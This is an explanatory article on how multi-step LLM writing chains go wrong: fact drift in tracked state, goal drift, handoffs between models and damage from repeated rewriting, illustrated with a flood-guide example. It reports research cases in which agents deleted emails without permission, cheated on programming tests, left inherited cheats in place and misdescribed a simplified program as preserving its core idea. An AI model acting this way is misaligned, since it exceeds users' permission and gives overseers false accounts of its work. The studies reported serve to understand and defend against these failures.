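Each time a model rewrites a summary, it can change a fact. In chapter 13 of one story, Dr Vale says she was born in 1961. The summary later gave the year as "approximately 1963", and in chapter 38 her date of birth is 6 February 1963. The summary was more than 4,000 words long by then, so a shortage of space wasn't the cause.

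Tracking the state cost about the same as summarising. A 100,000-word story by DeepSeek cost $1.32 with a tracked state and $1.39 with a summary, although the tracked version would have cost $2.28 without the discount for cached text. A 10,000-word story cost 17 cents with a tracked state and 2 cents with a single call. The state's list of past events never shrinks, and the final state for one 110,700-word novel was 18,500 words long.

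The method fails when the state is wrong. In a horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, the first chapter names a character Bishop Armitage, and a later one calls him Bishop Haldane. The state update recorded Haldane, and every later mention used that name. The model could have searched for the original name, but it almost never searches. The judge found 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in the version written with a summary.

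### ConWriter

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds checks that run before new text can change the state. It writes one scene at a time and keeps two kinds of memory. The fixed memory contains things that should never change, such as the premise, the rules of the world and the style. The changing memory contains events, relationships, times and unresolved promises.

For each scene, the model lists what must be true beforehand, what the scene must change and what it must not change. In the flood guide, the list for section 6 might look like this:

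- **Before:** section 2 has explained the second alert.
- **Must change:** the reader learns a route out of town.
- **Must not change:** the alert at which people leave.

The system checks the draft against this list and the memory, and checks more closely where the model's uncertainty about its wording seemed high. This is sensible because ConStory-Bench found higher uncertainty in contradictory passages from two Qwen models. If the system finds a violation, it rewrites only the sentences at fault and checks again. A scene that still fails after a set number of attempts doesn't enter the story or the memory.

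The team tested ConWriter on 20 ConStory-Bench requests at three minimum lengths, with o4-mini as the judge. These are the average errors per 10,000 words for three writing models:

| Minimum length | Direct writing | ConWriter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.06 | 86% |
| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.14 | 68% |
| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.17 | 51% |

ConWriter's benefit shrinks as stories get longer, and the evidence rests on few errors. At 12,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about 16 errors across its 20 stories when writing directly and about 8 with ConWriter. When the team removed parts of the system one at a time, the error rate rose from 0.13 to between 0.55 and 0.75. But the reduced versions wrote stories about twice as long as the full system did, so length may account for part of the rise.

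The checks use many tokens. On five requests, ConWriter used 3 times as many tokens as direct writing with Qwen3.5-Plus, 8 times as many with DeepSeek and 13 times as many with GPT-5.4-nano.

These checks also don't work well with every model. After repeated corrections, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini sometimes left the errors in place, or fixed them but missed the required length. Li and colleagues could report a ConWriter result for GPT-5 only at 3,000 words, because longer runs didn't reliably produce an acceptable story. A harness with such checks needs a limit on retries and a rule for what to do when it reaches that limit, such as reporting the problem to a person. Otherwise the chain can get stuck or, as a later section covers, damage the text by editing it repeatedly.

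### The flood guide's state file after section 3

A state file for the flood guide can be much simpler than either system's memory. After the first three sections, it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Source |
|---|---|
| The first alert means get ready. The second means leave. | Emergency plan, section 2 |
| Water reaches the first houses about four hours after the second alert. | Emergency plan, section 2 |
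| Harbour Road floods first. The way out is over Church Hill. | Emergency plan, section 1 |
| Readers photograph every room for their insurer at the first alert. | Chosen in section 3 |
| Papers go in a waterproof folder by the front door. | Chosen in section 3 |
| The guide always uses "alert", never "warning". | Chosen in section 2 |
| Still to do: section 4 explains how to ask a landlord for permission. | Promised in section 3 |
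| Still to do: section 6 explains the buses. | Promised in section 2 |
| Blank: the bus pick-up point. | Missing from the emergency plan |

The file leaves out anything later sections don't depend on, such as how to compare insurance policies. It also leaves out the outline, which every drafting call already receives.

The entry about photographs prevents a contradiction between sections 3 and 6. Without it, the draft of section 6 might include "Before you lock up, photograph every room for your insurer." Section 3 tells readers to do this at the first alert, and anyone who does it at the second loses time when they should be leaving. A review of section 6 by itself would probably miss the problem, because the advice looks good out of context. With the entry in its context, the drafting call can write "You have already photographed the rooms, so take the folder and go."

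The emergency plan doesn't mention photographs, so giving it to the drafting call wouldn't have helped. Recording matters most for choices made by the chain itself, because no other source contains them.

### How a wrong entry spreads

Now suppose that the call writing the note for section 2 mixes up the alerts. Section 2 correctly states that the water arrives about four hours after the second alert, but the entry in the state file says "first". The later drafting calls rely on the file:

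- Section 5 tells readers to finish packing within four hours of the first alert.
- Section 6 tells them to be over Church Hill by the same deadline.
- Section 7 says that after four hours it is too late to leave, so they should go upstairs.

If the second alert comes six hours after the first, people who follow section 7 will stay when the plan calls for them to leave. The final review may make things worse, because three sections and the state file agree and only section 2 differs. A reviewer looking for consistency could recommend changing section 2, even though it is the correct one.

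Guidepost 2 requires all times to match the emergency plan, so a reviewer can catch the error if it has the plan in its context, but not if it checks drafts only against the state file. A better safeguard is to store each entry with the exact sentence it came from, so the error can be caught when it enters the file. A program can confirm that the sentence appears in the plan or the finished section, and a model call can check that the entry means the same thing. Wan and Chen suggest checking new entries against the source chapters but haven't built or tested such a step.

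The harness should also log which drafting calls received each entry. If the mistake is found after section 7 is written, correcting the file helps only section 8. The harness can use the log to identify finished sections that may have used the wrong time and send them back for revision.

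## How a chain loses sight of its goal

A flood guide can be accurate and consistent and still fail its readers. Suppose every time and route matches the emergency plan, but the later sections gradually become a survey of equipment that tenants can't install. This is goal drift, a gradual departure of the work from its stated goal without anyone deciding to change it. It has at least four routes, which look different in the text and need different remedies:

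| Route | In the flood guide | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The goal drops out of the context | A summary loses the fact that half the readers rent | From some point on, only owners can follow the advice |
| A means replaces the end | Section 5 compares 30 torches and radios | One section far outgrows its use to the reader |
| A difficulty leads to an easier task | The emergency plan has no bus pick-up point, so section 6 gives tips on packing a car | The heading promises more than the text delivers |
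| Off-course work becomes the pattern | Sections 1 to 3 read like a report to the council, and so does section 4 | The fault continues although every call contains the goal |

An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* shows the first route. An agent reviewed an email inbox and suggested deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It obeyed in all 100 sessions until the harness compacted its context into a summary. When a scripted message then asked it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction.

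An agent can also break a rule it hasn't forgotten. In the programming tests of *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In two of the paper's examples, each step looks reasonable by itself. In the first, an agent has to identify an actress to answer a longer question. Its first search finds her, but it runs three more searches on the same film. In the second, a checking agent keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough, because its own job is to let nothing doubtful through.

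Third, a chain can lose sight of its goal when the task is hard or impossible. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with an impossible task may report the problem, or may break its instructions to get a result that looks like success. A writing call can nearly always get such a result, because it can produce 1,500 fluent words on a subject close to the one requested.

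### Six agents, four projects and one paper

Several of these routes appear in a case from the AI lab Lossfunk. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe a chain meant to go from a research idea to a finished machine-learning paper with little human help and a very simple harness. It had six agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. The idea agent combined two published papers into a new idea.
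2. The hypothesis agent turned the idea into claims that an experiment could test.
3. The planning agent wrote step-by-step instructions.
4. The evaluation agent checked the results and decided whether they were enough for a paper.
5. The revision agent chose what to change after a failure.
6. The outlining agent planned the paper.

Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the experiments and later wrote the paper from the outline. The agents shared a folder. Each agent's prompt listed the folder's files, but the agent had to decide which ones to open.

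Four ideas got as far as experiments:

| Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Teach game-playing agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners | Failed while the code was being written and run |
| Plan ahead by tree search inside a learned model of an unpredictable world | Failed at evaluation, after the tree search had disappeared |
| Train such a world model on what an image-reading model perceives, not on pixels | Failed at evaluation, because the system used for comparison was broken |
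| Detect attempts to get round a chatbot's safety training by how much its answers vary | Became a paper about why this doesn't work |

Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper and 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. One AI reviewer rated it a strong accept. Two other AI reviewers and a human each rated it a borderline accept.

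Trehan and Chopra sort what went wrong into six recurring failures:

| Failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Falling back on training data | Installing an outdated library against instructions | Leave technical details out of early stages and supply current documentation later |
| Implementation drift | Replacing a complex design with a simpler one after errors | Prepare several hypotheses, and check code before running it |
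| Loss of memory and context | Inventing new settings instead of using the planned ones | Put a settings file in every task prompt and keep a log of each session |
| Overexcitement | Calling the work "the first ever paper" in its field | Judge raw results, not the agent's reports, and have people tone down claims |
| Too little knowledge of the field | Continuing when the comparison system scored 95 per cent below its usual level | No specific remedy |
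| Poor scientific taste | Testing a claim with a single random starting point | Test a set of hypotheses, not one minimal one |

Two of these failures concern the goal directly. The tree-search project was meant to train the search and the world model together. After an hour, the program had completed less than 1 per cent of its training steps, and it kept hitting the cloud service's time limits. Claude Code treated the slowness as an error and rewrote the program around actor-critic learning, a simpler standard method without the tree search. In its log, Claude Code described the new version as preserving the project's core idea and being "vastly more efficient".

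The evaluation agent noticed that the project's name no longer fit what the code did, and asked for the change to be documented. But it also judged the change pragmatic and technically sound, which is true if the goal is a program that runs. The project's goal was to find out whether the tree search helped, and the new program couldn't be used to test that.

In the project on image perception, one mistake in rebuilding the comparison system led to a series of simplifications. Looking for the cause would have been better.

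The other failure appeared when the outlining agent planned the paper. The original idea and hypotheses were in the folder among many other files, but no call was required to read them, and the agent worked from the most recent files and results. The resulting paper listed experiments without explaining why they had been run. The remedy was to add logs and summaries of the project's history and to tell the outlining agent to use them alongside the results. The logs then became so numerous that managing them was a new problem.

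People did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They chose the ideas after consulting the original papers' authors, and ended most failed experiments before the revision agent could act. In the successful project, they noticed meaningless output that the evaluation agent had accepted. They also edited the paper with Claude Code, once for continuity and once to moderate its claims.

The case shows how these failures happen, but not how often they happen or whether the remedies work. It covers only four projects, and the team changed the chain as it went along and chose the last idea partly because it was easier to carry out. The models are also more than a year old.

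### Competing goals in a trading simulation

The best-known measurements of goal drift come from an experiment in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), in which a model managed a portfolio of simulated shares for an invented firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, gave the model a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter, the model received news and prices and could buy or sell shares. Each share suited either its goal or a competing one, such as maximising profit.

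In one version, emails and news articles argued for the competing goal without ever ordering the agent to adopt it. A pension fund might complain about poor returns, for example. The drift score compares the share of the available budget that went into the right stocks with and without this pressure:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share in a run without pressure and $\phi_e$ is the share in the test. If an agent puts 80 per cent into low-emission companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its score is 0.2.

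When the prompt stated the goal plainly, the four models tested scored between 0.25 and 0.37 with low emissions as the goal, and between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the goal. A stronger prompt, with the phrase "one and only goal" and an instruction to ignore the other goal, reduced drift significantly in every case.

Another version tested whether a temporary goal would replace the agent's real goal of low emissions. The agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards that goal, and then switch back. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the models drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, however, it kept a few shares that it should have sold.

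All the models were worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones. A document chain could easily make a similar mistake by writing new sections to the correct goal but leaving the earlier ones unchanged.

To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main reason. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of behaviour in their context, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

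### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Their score depends on what the agent holds at a given moment, so an agent can recover:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

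The $B$ terms are the amounts in the right shares, in the wrong shares and in total. An agent scores 0 if it has everything in the right shares, 0.5 if it has an even split, and 1 if it has everything in the wrong shares.

With profit as the goal, all the newer models stayed at or very near 0 through 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had them continue the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder test where the inherited record included a long temporary phase.

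These models still had the correct goal in their system prompt throughout, but they also had a long record of someone acting against it.

It is unclear how far this generalises. Menon and colleagues also had agents sort patients in a simulated emergency room, where they were told to put insured patients first but were pressured to go by medical need. In this task, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio, but they didn't test this.

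### What this suggests for chains that mix models

Many chains use a cheap model for most of the work and a strong one for the difficult parts. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the model changes halfway through a programming task. The table shows the percentage of the quality gap between the two models that was closed by using both in one run. Zero means the run did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100 per cent means it did as well as the stronger model alone.

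| Switch | Full record passed on | Record dropped, edited files kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 36% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 79% | 53% |

A strong model therefore did better without the weak model's record, while having the strong model's record helped a weak model. For the Claude pair, discarding the weak model's work and starting again with Opus even cost less than having Opus continue from the full record.

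In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in shopping, travel planning and web search. After reading a weaker model's history, a stronger model less often checked its work or mentioned the budget. Summarising that history reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Both experiments measured success at tasks, so they are better evidence of inherited habits than of inherited goals.

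Dropping the record can't help if the fault is in the work itself. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had leading models from late 2026 take over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. The models passed 81 per cent of these tests, compared with 97 per cent when they started the same tasks themselves. Most failures were in programming, and the final code still contained the cheat in 44 of the 56 failed programming runs. In many cases the new model flagged the cheat but left it in.

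For the flood guide, these results suggest that the strong model should write the goal statement, the outline and the first section or two, which a cheaper model can then use as a pattern. If a strong model revises a cheap model's draft, it should get the draft, the goal statement and the list of faults, but not the cheap model's searches and reasoning. It should also be allowed to replace the whole section. Nobody has tested this arrangement on documents.

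The trading simulation is only indirect evidence about writing. Its agents had two opposed goals and a fairly clear right answer every quarter, whereas a document has several compatible aims and no comparably clear answer. The agents also received emails arguing against their goal, which a document chain does not, and they worked in one continuous context, unlike the calls in a fixed chain. The closest parallel is a drafting call whose context contains several finished sections that all miss the document's goal in the same way.

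### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to repeat the original request, word for word, in every call. The flood request and the answers to the planning call's three questions total perhaps 60 words, so repeating them 27 times costs about 2 cents at Claude Fable 5's prices. An agent's harness can do the same at each compaction. The harness in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt and adds the summary after it, so no summary can change the request.

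Reminding a model of its goal reduces drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) studied long conversations, including rewriting tasks, and found that drift levelled off over time and that goal reminders lowered the level. In the inbox experiment, restating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 in 100, which is still a lot. Repetition mainly protects against forgetting, but the agents in the trading simulation drifted even though their goal was in the context throughout.

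Another defence is to keep the request and the goal statement in a file that drafting and reviewing calls can read but not change. This prevents a chain from adjusting the goal to fit the text, which is also why drafting calls shouldn't change guideposts. It doesn't prevent a call from ignoring the goal. Claude Code, for example, could abandon the tree search without touching the idea file. A locked file also preserves any mistake in the goal statement, so it should include the request in the person's own words.

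Reviewers should compare each section with the request as well as with the outline, because a section that follows the outline can still be wrong if the outline has drifted from the request. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) found a similar problem in programming, where agents wrote tests based on their own reading of the specification, so the tests confirmed any misreading. In the runs that succeeded, the agents mostly checked their work against something independent.

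For section 6, a reviewing call could receive only the request, the person's answers and the section, and write down what a reader without a car could do after reading it. If it writes "pack a car efficiently", the section has drifted, even if it matches the outline. The call needs the person's answers because the 12-word request is so vague that almost any text about floods would fit it. The whole document needs a similar check, because every part of Lossfunk's list of experiments could have passed a review by itself. A reviewer may also judge work from its own chain too generously, as a later section discusses.

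A supervising agent that steps in during the work is less certain to help. Shen and colleagues tried one on search questions. With prompting alone, it raised a single agent's score by 1.84 points but made the results of a five-agent team worse. After special training, it added 6.66 points for the single agent and 5.34 for the team. Most people who build a writing chain can't train a supervisor, so theirs would have to rely on prompting alone.

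None of these defences works well when a call is given a task it can't do. The call then needs an acceptable way to fail, such as the marked blanks in the flood guide. If it can leave a blank for the pick-up point, it is less likely to write about something else.

### When a change of goal is justified

Lossfunk's successful paper didn't keep to its original goal either. The plan was to detect attempts to get round a chatbot's safety training by sending it the same prompt several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varied, on the theory that such attempts would make the answers vary more. The method worked poorly in the first experiment. The revision agent then changed the question from whether the method works to why it fails, and the hypothesis agent replaced its five hypotheses with seven new ones. The final paper reports that the method missed 85 to 98 per cent of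 harmful prompts, mainly because well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words each time.

This change of goal came from a discovery, while the loss of the tree search was drift. The experiment ran and produced evidence against the idea, whereas the tree-search program was only slow, which is not evidence either way. The revision agent also changed the goal openly, and the later stages worked from the new version. Claude Code kept the old name for a different method.

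Even a justified change of goal warrants some suspicion, because a chain can always switch to a goal that fits its existing results. One of the new hypotheses predicted that the method would do worse than simpler methods on a set of prompts where it had already failed. The tests on a second set of prompts were better evidence.

Suppose an agent working on the flood guide checks a flood map before writing section 6 and finds that the road over Church Hill floods within an hour of the second alert. Many people without cars couldn't get out in time, so telling everyone to leave at the second alert would be dangerous. That is a reason to change the goal, and it comes from outside the chain. The agent should stop, show the person the map and propose a new goal statement, perhaps with an earlier departure for people who need the bus. A missing pick-up point wouldn't be a reason to change the goal,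 because it makes section 6 harder to write but the readers still need to leave.

If the person agrees to the change, replacing the goal statement may not be enough. Menon and colleagues changed an agent's system prompt to the opposite goal after 15 quarters, and Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The harness should therefore start the remaining sections in fresh contexts and send back for revision any of sections 1 to 5 that rely on the second alert.

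## How repeated rewriting damages a text

When a finished section is sent back for revision, the model usually writes the whole section out again. It regenerates even the sentences it should keep word by word, so any of them can come out slightly different. The next pass receives only the new version, so it can't restore what the last one lost.

Suppose two sentences from section 6 of the flood guide go through three passes, each with a sensible instruction:

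| Pass | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | | Leave at the second alert. If anyone at home uses an electric oxygen machine, leave at the first. |
| 1 | Make it friendlier | When the second alert comes, it's time to go. If someone at home relies on medical equipment, set off earlier. |
| 2 | Make it shorter | Leave at the second alert, or earlier if you have medical needs. |
| 3 | Use simpler words | Leave when you get the alert, and allow extra time if anyone is unwell. |

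None of the instructions required different advice, but after the third pass the person with the oxygen machine can no longer tell from the guide that they should leave at the first alert, and no reader can tell which alert it refers to. Each version is close to the one before, so a reviewer who compares only neighbouring versions could approve all three.

### DELEGATE-52

This kind of damage is hard to measure because nobody has a correct edited version to compare with the model's. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this problem by pairing every edit with its reverse. For example, one instruction is to split a non-profit's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, and the reverse is to merge the files back into one in date order. Carrying out both perfectly would restore the original document, so any difference in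 content is damage.

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including Python code, crystallography, recipes, music notation and fiction. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and some related files that the edits don't need. A run has ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and every interaction starts with a fresh context. For most fields, a purpose-built program scores how much of the content survived. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect it.

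All 19 models lost content, about 50 per cent on average. The best three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost about 25 per cent on average. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it keeps at least 98 per cent of the content. Python was the only field where most models met that standard, and 17 did. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

GPT-5.2 did worse on ordinary prose than on repetitive, structured text. GPT-5.4 kept 91 per cent of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 per cent of those of about 10,000, which is a reason to revise the flood guide one section at a time. Removing the unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8 per cent. The weakest models mostly dropped content, but the strongest did most of their damage by corrupting content that stayed in the document. A word count can detect missing content but not these errors.

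### Why the damage slows down

If each round trip preserved the same share $r$ of the content, the share left after ten would be $r^{10}$. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 per cent after one round trip, so the prediction is

$$0.968^{10} \approx 0.72$$

The measured score was 80.9 per cent. The same calculation for other models also predicts too much damage:

| Model | After one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
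|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

Gemini lost 13.4 points in the first five round trips and only 5.7 in the last five. One likely reason is that the losses were concentrated in some of the runs. In 38 per cent of Gemini's runs, the score fell by 10 points or more in at least one round trip, and these large drops made up 86 per cent of its total loss. A score of 96.8 per cent therefore means that most documents came back nearly intact and a few were badly damaged, not that every document lost about 3 per cent. If the documents hardest for a model tend to fail early, the average falls more slowly afterwards, as in Hamilton's model of agents' failure rates.

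The other reason is that most environments in the test have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones, and repeats do less harm. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 kept 87 per cent of the content when it repeated one pair of edits ten times, and 67 per cent when the edits varied. Revisions of a flood guide seldom repeat earlier ones, so the damage to the guide might slow down less than in the test.

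When Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. The first score is also a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so a builder who tests a chain with a single revision can easily pick the wrong model.

### Would better tools have helped?

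In the main test, the models returned whole files as text. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models a basic harness that could read files, write files and run Python. All four did worse with the harness, scoring 6 points lower on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 per cent.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to this result in the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, which is about the paper. He argued that reading a file and writing it all back is the same round trip with an extra step. Coding agents usually have a command that replaces one exact passage and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. This harness had no such command, although a model could write a Python script to do the same. Other commenters pointed out that the study had no human baseline. A developer of coding tools doubted that replacing passages is any more accurate than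 a full rewrite with current models. Another commenter agreed, and thought the main advantages of replacing passages were speed and cost.

Willison's objection is strongest for small corrections. Many DELEGATE-52 edits reorganise the entire document, such as splitting a set of accounts into eight files, which can't be done by replacing one passage. The choice of tools can still make a large difference. In *DocOps*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) set agents 210 tasks on spreadsheets, slides, PDFs and word-processor files. GPT-5.5, a newer model than any in DELEGATE-52, passed 14 per cent of them with a fixed set of document tools, 52 per cent with a command line, and 67 per cent in OpenAI's Codex with instructions for each file type. Destructive editing was a common failure, such as breaking a spreadsheet's formulas or turning structured content into flat text. These were single tasks, so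 the scores don't measure how damage builds up over repeated edits.

In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Laban and colleagues describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and say that it doesn't measure whether users get what they want. Products can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. The paper also says that reversible edits exclude requests such as "improve the style", which is most of what a revision call does. But the models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, which probably made the edits easier to reverse and the scores too high.

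The models are improving quickly. GPT-4o kept 14.7 per cent of the content, and GPT-5.4, in a version 16 months newer, kept 71.5 per cent. The models of late 2026 probably lose less than 25 per cent, but it would be unwise to assume they lose nothing.

### Telephone games

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested much longer chains on much shorter texts. Small models translated passages of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back 100 times. In the original version of one news story, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the version produced after 100 round trips through Thai, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a large rock, and there had been an explosion.

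To measure the distortion, another model broke each version into separate claims and checked them against the original. Several things made it worse:

- **A distant language.** Thai did the most damage, while French, German and Dutch did little.
- **More languages per round.** In chains that passed through two or four languages each time, only 5 to 8 per cent of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds.
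- **A weaker model in the chain.** Adding Mistral to a Llama chain increased the distortion. In Thai, the pair did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone.

Translation wasn't essential. When the models only rephrased English news stories, accuracy also fell steadily and was still falling after 100 rounds.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, reduced the damage. Near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. This makes sense because a model with almost no randomness gives the same output for the same input, so once a rewrite leaves the text unchanged, later rewrites will too. At the highest temperature tested, accuracy kept falling. Stricter prompts also helped, especially one that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail.

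The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so current models should distort a text far more slowly. The effect of the prompt may carry over to them better than the rate of distortion does. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) repeats a different telephone game, by Liu and colleagues (2025), in which 15 agents passed on a message in their own words. The original instructions told the agents to be as accurate as possible, and without that phrase the meaning drifted significantly faster. The researchers couldn't statistically distinguish this faster rate from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, though the estimate was too uncertain to show that the two were equal.

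A revision prompt should specify what to preserve, because "make this friendlier" doesn't specify how much accuracy matters. But such an instruction isn't enough by itself. The standard prompt in the broken-telephone study included an instruction to preserve all the original meaning, and the models still dropped the lorry driver from the story.

### Editing passages instead of sections

The most direct protection is to have the model output only the passages it changes. Suppose the review of section 6 finds that it doesn't say what to do if no bus comes and gives the wrong number of hours before the water arrives. The revision call can return two replacements, each with the exact old passage and the new one. The harness makes each replacement only if the old passage occurs exactly once. Every other sentence stays as it was, and the call returns perhaps 150 words instead of 1,500.

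*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) tested a similar method for research papers. The model may replace up to 40 consecutive lines. A program then rejects the edit if the paper no longer typesets, or if it contains a citation missing from the bibliography or a number missing from the experimental records. After a rejected edit, the last good version remains.

In Yang's main comparison, rewriting a whole block changed an unrelated fact in all 192 cases, and line editing changed it in none. This doesn't show how often models make such changes, because Yang scripted the edits, including the change to the fact. A second test is more useful because it used a live model, Qwen3.7-Plus. At first, a quarter of the model's edits failed because it tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the program didn't allow. After Yang changed one line of the prompt to explain a way round this, the program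 accepted every edit, and the share of all faults fixed rose from about 70 to 85 per cent. In the first version of the test, about one in 18 accepted edits failed to preserve the unrelated fact, so the program's checks weren't complete. Yang works for the company whose writing product uses PatchWrite.

*RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on each edit in a contract before the edit starts. The contract specifies the version being edited, the files that may change, the maximum number of changed lines and the exact phrases that must stay. For a request to change a paper's title, the limit was two lines. In tests with three small models, replacing the whole file succeeded in 8 of 179 runs, while editing under a contract succeeded in 84 to 89 per cent. The researchers deliberately introduced faults during the runs, so ordinary editing would go wrong less often. They also tried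 Git, the standard program for merging versions of a file. It merged 176 of 180 edits without reporting a conflict but let through 123 of the introduced faults, because it checks only whether changes overlap.

A correct change to one passage can make another passage wrong. If section 2 renames the second alert the "red alert", sections 6 and 7 need the new name too. Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six models on this problem in *LEDGER*. When the models had the whole document in context but changed only the target passage, the document was still consistent 56 per cent of the time. The LEDGER method first maps which passages refer to or depend on each other, gives the model only the relevant ones, and checks references and terms after the edit. This raised the figure to 76 per cent. In the flood guide, the log of which sections used each state-file entry can serve as a simple map.

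### Checks between versions

The harness should keep every version and run the same comparisons after each edit. A program is better suited to making these comparisons than a model asked whether two versions mean the same thing. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 make that judgment, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the exact scores on the harder cases. Models also tended to overrate documents that looked much like the original but contained serious errors.

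| Check | What it catches | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on changed lines | A small correction that becomes a rewrite | One wrong word |
| Locked figures, names and quotations | "Four hours" becomes "a few hours" | "Four hours after the second alert" becomes "after the first" |
| Locked sentences | Any change to a vital instruction | A new sentence nearby that contradicts it |
| Comparison with the first approved version | Gradual drift over several passes | Mistakes already in that version |

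For the flood guide, it makes sense to lock the sentences about when to leave, and every place, time and phone number from the emergency plan. Locks also preserve mistakes, so the harness needs a way to unlock text when the plan changes or a reviewer finds an error.

Some revisions do require a full rewrite. If the person mentions partway through that half the readers rent, replacing a few passages won't make a section written for homeowners work for everybody. It is then safest to rewrite from the emergency plan and the earliest approved draft, not from the latest of several rewrites. One call can also make the text friendlier, shorter and simpler, which leaves fewer chances to lose a detail such as the oxygen machine than three separate calls would. If the person wants to choose between three tones, the harness should produce all three from the same draft, so that an omission in one doesn't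 carry over to the others.

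## How ideas narrow in a chain without outside input

A chain can lose variety even when it gets every fact right. Suppose each section of the flood guide opens with a short example of a household. The first drafting call describes a couple with two children and a dog, and the state file records them. The next call describes a similar family, and by section 8 the guide has shown eight versions of the same household. A reviewer would find no errors, but the guide would never cover someone like a night-shift worker who sleeps through the daytime alert.

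An attractor is a feature that repeated calls tend towards whatever text they start from, such as a tone, length, subject or page layout.

### Attractors in the telephone game

The telephone games in the previous section tested whether facts survived. An earlier study, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), tracked how the character of the text changed. It took its method and the idea of an attractor from research on how stories change as people retell them. A model received a text written by a person, along with an instruction, and its output became the input for the next call. Each chain ran for 50 steps. The study used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it.

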